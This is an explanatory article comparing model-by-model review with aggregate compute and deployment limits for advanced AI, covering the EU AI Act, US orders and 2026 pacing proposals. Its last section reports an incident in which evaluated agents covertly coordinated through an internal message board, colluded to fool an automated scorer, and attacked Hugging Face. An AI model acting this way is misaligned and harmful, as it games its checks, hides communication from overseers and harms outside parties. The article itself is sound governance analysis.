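# Regulating Advanced AI by Model or in Aggregate: Review, Compute Limits and Deployment Limits

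## What can an AI safety rule measure and limit?

An AI safety rule is a law, a licence condition or a company's own commitment that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as a large cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or AI systems that people can no longer control. Under *model-by-model review*, somebody tests and judges each AI model before its developer may train it further, use it or release it. A rule can also set an *aggregate limit*, which caps a total across models, such as all the computing a company does in a year, regardless of what each model is like. During 2026, AI companies, researchers and legislators began to propose concrete ways to slow the most advanced development or set conditions on it, and the choice between the two approaches became a practical one.

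### Models, training and compute

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. The *developer* (the company or laboratory that makes the model) sets these through *training* rather than by hand. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. The first stage, pretraining, uses a huge body of text and other data. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions or write software. They often derive several models from one original, some specialised and some smaller and cheaper to run.

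*Inference* is running a finished model to produce outputs. Deployment is external when the outputs go to customers, and internal when the developer uses the model for its own work, such as writing the code for its next model. A company can use a model internally without ever releasing it, so a rule that begins at release does not cover that use.

Training and inference both use *compute*, which can mean the amount of calculation or the hardware that performs it. A limit on compute can therefore be a limit on operations or on chips. The usual unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Advanced models need so many that developers spread the work over many thousands of chips. A single chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would take almost 32,000 years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

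*Training compute* is the FLOP used to train a model, as distinct from running it. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on AI regulation around 2023, explained that it appeals to regulators because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest models of the time also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at them would spare small developers. Toner and Fist still doubted that compute would be a sufficient measure on its own, partly because new methods might use it differently or use less of it. As *algorithmic efficiency* rises, developers get more capability from each FLOP, so a fixed number of FLOP permits more capable models.

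### What a rule can act on

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes a rule's target from the mechanism that acts on it. Its long list of targets includes measured capabilities, the supply of chips, and human researchers. For most purposes, five targets are enough: the single model, total compute, deployment, the developer, and risk itself.

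A rule about single models has to specify which models it covers. Besides training compute, the workshop participants suggested using test scores, the money or energy spent on development, and the number of users. Toner and Fist pointed out that the phrase "frontier AI" is ambiguous. It can mean the most advanced models at the time, a group that changes every few months, or every model above a fixed level of danger, a group that only grows. They thought the first definition more workable for regulation, though a rule based on it would stop covering a model once better ones appeared, even if the model was as dangerous as before.

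A regulator that limits total compute does not need to know much about any individual model. The limit can apply to a company or a country, and can cover either the chips it holds or the FLOP it performs. A related approach, the *compute allocation rule*, governs the shares of a company's compute that go to customers, safety research and capability research, without limiting the total.

Deployment rules limit who may use a model, for what, and on what scale. They can also cover a developer's internal use. One option from the AI Futures Project would require developers to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it in their own AI research. They could sell the model to the public during that wait.

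Rules can also apply to developers based on their revenue or research spending, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Some bills combine this approach with training-compute thresholds. Utah's HB 286 applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

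Risk is the hardest of the five to measure. The other four are stand-ins for it, as the AI Futures Project concedes about its own compute proposals. Ideally, the group would have the government limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance per month that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, with independent assessors supplying the estimates. The group itself compares this figure with the much stricter American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A developer under a risk limit would gain from choosing a safer but less efficient design, which it would not under a compute limit. But risk estimates depend on judgement, so companies will lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a firm it dislikes. Counting FLOP leaves much less room for either. Nearly every rule in the debate involves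 this trade-off, because the quantities that matter most for safety tend to be the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Thresholds, caps and gates

Two rules can measure the same quantity and use the same number but have very different effects. A developer that crosses a *threshold* of 10^26 FLOP of training compute takes on duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents, and may then go ahead. A *cap* at the same number bars every developer from exceeding it, however good its safety plan.

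A *capability gate* blocks the training or use of a model above a stated capability level until stated safeguards exist. Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme along these lines in *Coordinated Pausing*. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development activities, and other developers are notified. The delay depends on how soon the safeguards are in place. A well-prepared company might face no delay, and a gate whose conditions nobody can meet works as a cap.

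Governments can also tax an activity or subsidise its alternative, which leaves a developer free to pay and carry on. Or they can require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to particular uses. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, at least 70% for serving external customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results the companies publish. Each minimum limits the compute left for other uses. A 100% minimum for customers would leave none for frontier training and so amount to a pause, although companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

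A rule can also combine approaches. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives to move compute and staff from those activities to safety work, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this plan than they do today.

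### An illustrative developer

A hypothetical company with made-up figures illustrates these differences. It can perform 10^28 FLOP a year, about what 317,000 of the chips described above would deliver running continuously. It devotes 60% of this to capability research, 30% to customers and 10% to safety research. It uses 10^27 FLOP of the capability share to train one flagship model, then derives several other models from it.

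| Use of compute | Share | FLOP a year | Share under the AI Futures Project's example | FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including training | 60% | 6 × 10^27 | 5% | 0.5 × 10^27 |
| Customers | 30% | 3 × 10^27 | 70% | 7 × 10^27 |
| Safety research | 10% | 1 × 10^27 | 25% | 2.5 × 10^27 |

The flagship takes a tenth of the year's compute. It exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP tenfold, which triggers duties, but the company can still train it. Under the example allocation, the capability share shrinks to half of what the flagship needs, so the company would have to save up two years of that share for one such training run, leaving none for experiments.

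The 10^26 threshold counts compute, as the aggregate limits do, but it belongs with model-by-model review because the count starts again with each model. If the company gave up its flagship and trained sixty separate models with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP each, none would cross the threshold, but together they would use 5.94 × 10^27 FLOP, almost the entire capability share and nearly six times the flagship's training compute. Toner and Fist drew a parallel with American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers respond by splitting large payments into small ones.

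Sixty modest models are not equivalent to one very strong model. If the danger comes from what a single model can do, a rule should measure each model separately, because an aggregate limit can miss a dangerous one. A cap that halved the company's total to 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year would still leave ample room for the flagship. In principle, the company could even use the whole allowance to train one model with five times the flagship's compute, without any regulator examining it.

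### Why the choice became pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave a count of 1,224 a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. The signatories believed their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would need. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

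*Pacing* here means deliberately influencing when AI systems above a given capability level are created. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected to the word and accused the signatories of playing down the danger. The IFP found the term too vague to guide policy. It judged that near-automation of AI research had some empirical support, but that the case for serious risk, and for pacing as the remedy, rested more on qualitative argument.

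US officials were by then intervening against particular models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The letter was about the speed of the field as a whole, which no order about a single product could control.

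Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face, during an evaluation that July. His three-step plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then worldwide. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

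President Trump opposed an AI slowdown. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) attributed his position to competition with China and a preference for minimal regulation, and described Congress as too divided to act. The administration had resisted AI regulation before the pacing debate began. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would mostly have required safety plans and incident reports. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) gives no specifics, and he continued to describe AI as a race.

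In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation and named five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei, in giving this reason, seems to assume that only the United States or Anthropic would pause, and that he should say whether he would want a pause that bound everyone.

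Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei's essay recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

At the end of 2026, the federal government's own measure was a voluntary accord with six technology companies. In early December, the White House set deadlines of 31 December for an external auditor to monitor model safety and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These milestones concern how companies supervise their models and do not limit compute or the pace of development. A law could still set such limits. Democrats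 won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

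## How does model-by-model review work?

Model-by-model review is a sequence of steps that ideally begins before a model exists and continues after its release. Laws and proposals share most of these steps, but differ on what should trigger a review and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a model that does badly in review.

### From notification to release

A regulator cannot examine every model, so it needs a threshold for deciding which ones to review. Developers have to know early whether they will meet it, so most rules use training compute, sometimes combined with the company's spending or revenue. A developer that expects to meet the threshold notifies the regulator, preferably before training starts, to leave time to arrange tests.

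Testers need a model they can run, even if it is only partly trained. They set tasks that stand in for the harm in question, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing an attack that exploits it. They try to get the model's best performance, since too little effort on their part would understate the danger. In *red-teaming*, they act as attackers and try to defeat the model's safeguards.

Test results show what a model can do, but its risk also depends on who will have access, how well the safeguards hold and how much damage a failure could cause, so the risk assessment covers these too. A model that can write cyberattacks is less dangerous if only twenty vetted security firms can use it than if it is on a public website. Depending on the assessment, the developer may have to train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its users or restrict access. It may also have to guard the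 model's *weights*, the learned parameters, because a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards. Someone then decides whether the developer can proceed with the model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, sets out these steps for a federal regulator in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Each large developer would publish a safety framework. In it, the developer would explain how it tests for each type of risk and why those tests are good enough. It would also specify which test results oblige it to act, and at what point it would tell the government.

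Government examiners then check whether the company follows its framework, and whether the framework itself meets federal standards. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with the first check, but would keep the second with the government because it involves policy judgements. Examiners would both test models and inspect the company, since each method catches failures that the other misses. For example, they might learn from a test that a model exceeded a danger level and the company did nothing, or from an inspection that the company never ran the test.

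If the company and its examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model stops until they agree. After release, an incident report or a whistleblower can prompt a new examination. This work takes staff, and ARI expects the number of examinations to strain the government more than their difficulty will, as the number of developers grows and they produce more versions of their models with heavy modifications.

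### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act puts much of this sequence into law for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024) calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 chips would reach the threshold in a year.

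A company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or reach warrant it.

Under the Act, the provider (the company that places the model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware that runs it. It does not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model above the 10^25 threshold.

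A model's compute total depends on which activities count. A recital in the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced with a model. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measures pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The highest figure they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14%. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and regulators would have to recount each time if fine-tuning were included.

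Counting training compute, with or without fine-tuning, can understate a model's capabilities, because some estimates suggest that improvements made after pretraining can raise them as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1% for fine-tuning. The total, 8.08 × 10^24 FLOP, is under the threshold, but the finished model might perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The 1% figure dates from 2024. If developers shift more of their compute to the later stages of training, a count of pretraining alone will leave out more of the total.

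Companies often modify models that others made. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that does so becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the hypothetical company's flagship, which took 10^27 FLOP to train, a third is about 3.3 × 10^26. An outside company could therefore use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the Act's threshold, to modify the flagship without becoming a provider under this test. If the original developer makes the changes, the Commission treats them as part of the same model's development, and the developer's existing duties continue.

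The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before training a model.

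### Should compute decide which models to examine?

Heim and Koessler think regulators should generally use training compute only to choose which models get a closer look. A company whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model. The safeguards should then depend on the test results. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the model needs no special protection, however much compute went into it. They would accept precautionary safeguards triggered by compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

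Their case for compute goes somewhat beyond the advantages that Toner and Fist listed. Developers can estimate compute before training begins. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Another advantage, in their view, is that compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it to stay under the threshold will generally produce a weaker, less risky model.

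Critics reply that compute is a poor proxy for risk. A model trained with a great deal of compute may be harmless, and a small model built for a dangerous purpose may cause harm. Heim and Koessler agree, calling compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. A 2024 paper by Hooker questioned the proxy and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler respond mainly that the paper misjudged what the thresholds are for. Some errors that would be unacceptable in a rule about safeguards are acceptable in a first filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary round of tests.

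That defence works much better for harmless models that the filter catches than for dangerous ones that it misses, which may never be tested. Heim and Koessler leave some of those dangerous models to other regulation, such as rules for specialised models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a different objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Advanced AI products now often combine several models with scaffolding, which is software that lets them use tools or work through long tasks. The products' capabilities and risks depend increasingly on this software and on the compute used to run them. A developer can therefore make a product more dangerous without using more training compute. This is a problem for testing as well as for the filter, because testing a model on its own can miss what the whole product can do.

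Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators could keep the trigger up to date. There are good reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold, so slow administration is only part of the difficulty. Heim and Koessler note that rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. For example, if the compute needed for a given capability halved each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take 1.25 × 10^24 three years later and fall below a threshold of 10^25.

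Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing, by about fourfold a year according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the leading models falls to 1% of their compute in about three years and four months. Cheaper computing also brings smaller companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too high to catch every model above a given level of danger and too low to single out the most advanced ones. Legislators have to decide which of these groups they want to cover before anyone can say how to update the threshold.

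Heim and Koessler's strongest reply is that a regulator that wants notice before training has to rely on something it can estimate from the developer's plans, and compute is the best such measure of the model itself. They agree that risk estimates, capability tests and *effective compute*, which adjusts the FLOP count for algorithmic efficiency, all track danger better than compute does. But all three are much harder to measure, and a regulator can't test a model before it is trained or count its users before it is released.

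Like training compute, a company's research spending is known before training, so it could also be used to trigger review. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on features of the company instead of compute. These features are a less direct measure of any particular model, but gains in algorithmic efficiency would not make them obsolete the way they can make a compute threshold obsolete.

### Federal testing in the United States

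The US government has tried basing oversight first on a model's training compute and then on its capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government if they were developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share their red-team results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

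Trump's own order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", took a quite different approach. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified procedure for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches the threshold they choose becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the procedure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

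The focus on cyberattacks reflects the administration's account of the danger. In a brief on the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that AI models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. The threshold does not depend on biological weapons or loss of control, so a model dangerous only in those ways would not be covered.

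Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can also work with officials to choose trusted partners that will get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* (2026). The government itself may get access for up to 30 days, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for that. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the section does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance.

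A developer that takes part learns little about how the government judges its model. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that officials need to share results only "as appropriate" and face no deadline for responding. The evidence is classified and the order does not define the standard for designation, so a developer also has little information with which to contest the label. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asked whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A company may not feel free to refuse a federal agency's request while the agency is still examining a product that is ready for sale.

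ARI's executive summary claims that the Trump administration is already going further and "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it doesn't name a release. The interventions against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that Fortune reported support part of this claim, since they temporarily kept advanced models from customers.

But Anthropic was complying with export controls, which are binding law and separate from the voluntary framework, and it suspended models already in use. Two episodes also do not amount to a regular practice. The phrase "unspecified criteria" fairly describes what the public can see, because the order's threshold is secret. Officials may have criteria, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

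### Proposals for a power to block

Amodei thought the June order was a step in the right direction but wanted binding rules. He had previously favoured laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and premature rules might have missed the real ones. In June he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this reason no longer held, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that AI posed a serious threat to cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps soon after them AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. He wanted AI to be regulated like aviation, where an aircraft has to pass technical inspections and the regulator can ground it.

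Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. Qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block a model's deployment if they found an unacceptable danger. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted the blocking power confined to the four risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

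| | EU AI Act | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP |
| Size of developer | No condition | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | At least $100 million on AI training in the past year |
| Risks | Systemic risks | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that speeds up the other three | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research; manipulation; autonomy |
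| What the authorities can stop | Availability on the EU market | Deployment | Development, internal use and release |

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, includes the objection that the company's compute figure of 10^25 FLOP is too low because today's frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much. This is a critic's estimate and may be wrong, though fourfold yearly growth would produce a gap that large in a little over three years. The conditions on revenue and research spending answer much of the complaint, since a small company could cross 10^25 FLOP and still fall outside the framework. Anthropic also proposes to review the criteria every year and eventually replace compute with measures of capability, and ARI has a similar plan.

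The right to block a model gives officials considerable power over private companies, and ARI would limit that power through the courts. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a judge to extend it. The judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This standard protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it may be hard to meet for a model that has just finished training and has not yet harmed anyone.

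The June framework dealt with deployment, but by November Amodei wanted government to be able to act earlier and on less evidence of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under his proposal, the authorities could follow a defined procedure to block training and internal use as well as release.

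Amodei's fifth principle, pacing, is a capability gate. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards for each, and it could block training as well as deployment. He suggests that CAISSI, a body within the federal standards agency NIST, set the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to capping compute and that his essay proposes no values for the thresholds. In Hot Air's summary, the agency could block models beyond those that present an imminent risk. Officials using an ordinary blocking power have to show that a model is dangerous, but under the gate they would have to show only that it is highly capable, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

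Neither summary gives Amodei's reasons for preferring gates to caps, but the essay's opening argument suggests one. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing to hold the model back. If he is right, a rule should treat careful and careless companies differently, which a compute cap does not do. A cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on any one training run would bar the hypothetical company's flagship even if its safeguards were excellent. The cap would also allow more capable models every year as algorithms improved, while a gate tied to capability would keep applying at the capability level the agency set.

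A review that models must pass before release needs tests that companies cannot easily game, and thezvi doubts that Amodei has shown how to get them. The major developers already test their models before release, and he sees no guarantee that a legal requirement to do so would have any force. He expects that a company acting in bad faith could easily satisfy the formal requirements of a risk report. He gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

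Blocking a training run also raises the timing problem that led Heim and Koessler to rely on compute, because the agency would have to decide before anyone could measure the model's capabilities. It could judge by the developer's previous model, or test partly trained versions during the run and halt it if one passed a threshold. It could also estimate the new model's capabilities from the planned training compute, but review at that stage would then depend on the same crude proxy as a compute cap.

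## Which risks can model-by-model review miss?

Even a careful review covers only one model, in the form the testers ran. It can miss risks from how people run the model afterwards, from models a company never submits for review, and from the combined effects of many copies or models. The tests can also give misleading results.

### Capability added after training

As Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, combining models, adding software and using more inference can all make a product more capable without more training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's threshold with the revoked American one and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

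Running a model many times on the same problem can greatly increase the chance of solving it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs it 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of getting at least one solution. That person still has to pick out the solution from the failures, which is easy for a program that either works or crashes but hard for a business plan. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real gain is usually smaller.

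Legislators wrote the thresholds when more pretraining was the main way to improve a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the returns from pretraining seemed to be falling and that companies were turning to methods that use more compute at inference. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the slowdown. The thresholds have a problem either way, because extra inference adds capability even if the returns from pretraining aren't falling.

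The best reply is that the European Commission can also designate models by capability and must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo grants this, but he expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the law's word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission has limited resources and needs some way to decide which models to look at.

The leading developers' flagship models cross the threshold anyway, so for them the trigger matters less than the testing that follows. Testers can give a model a large inference budget and the same software customers will get. But they have to guess how much inference other people will later pay for, and better software may make the test results out of date within months. An approval would therefore have to state the tools and inference budget it covers, and lapse if the developer went well beyond them.

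### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Other models are never released, but their developers may use them for sensitive work, including designing more capable successors.

Pistillo calls it an "open question" whether EU law covers such models. The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the software that puts it to use. The Act applies to companies that place either on the EU market. It also applies to companies that put a *system* "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU, but it does not use that phrase for models. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, acknowledges that someone could cite this omission to argue that using a model internally does not bring it under the Act.

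The Act also exempts research and testing before deployment, and models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. On Pistillo's reading, it would still cover a model that staff use in their everyday work.

The Commission's guidelines support part of this reading. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model that runs part of a commercial service could meet this test, but a research prototype probably would not.

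Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and pre-release testing are generally out of scope. Both can be right, because a company may use one unreleased model to serve customers and another only for experiments.

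If a company intends to sell a model, its duties can start well before the sale. The EU's voluntary code of practice tells signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue only if the risks are acceptable. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the AI Act by saying that its rules cover the life cycle of models.

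Her answer works less well for a powerful model that the company never means to release. OpenAI's technical report describes the model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an internal research prototype not meant for release. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls the Act's treatment of unreleased models a structural flaw. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that OpenAI had to report the July attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

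On 29 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the laboratories' accidents as the first real test of the rules. The position of research models under the rules will stay uncertain until the Commission or a court decides a case.

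This gap comes from the wording of one law, and legislators can close it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, although Huxiu's commentary notes that the main disclosure duties in American state laws still begin at deployment. ARI and Amodei would extend review to internal use. But testing a model means running it, and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so containment rules would have to apply before a model's review has produced any results.

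### What many copies can do together

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, each *agent* (a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. To measure their full ability, it left out some of the safeguards in its commercial products.

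Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI to reconstruct what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software service inside OpenAI as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer.

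About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The researchers believe they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 95% of these agents were copies of the unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own result but gave the others useful information. OpenAI likewise reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had pooled work and computing power to go well beyond what one of them might have achieved alone.

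The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught errors in this analysis, expected that some remained, and warned that the analysis might exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it could redact non-public information. OpenAI's own investigation supports their main findings, though it drew partly on their work.

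A review that tested one agent at a time could have measured the research model's skill at cyberattacks, but not what hundreds of copies would do once they could communicate. Reviewers can also test groups of agents, and in this case earlier evidence was available. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signals.

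An examiner with access to these records might have demanded changes before July. The case for changes was less clear at the time, though, because OpenAI measured the rise in unauthorised communication only during its investigation, using monitoring it had improved with hindsight.

A limit on the number of agents would probably have made the attack smaller without ruling it out. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and a rule had allowed only 1,000. If the same share had joined the message board, 60 would have participated instead of 1,200. But in the incident, just over 50 agents found the board within a few hours and sent more than a thousand messages, so 60 could have been enough to start a similar collaboration. Fewer than 60 might have joined, because a smaller group leaves fewer messages for other agents to find. The limit also wouldn't have reduced how long each agent could reason,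 and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board.

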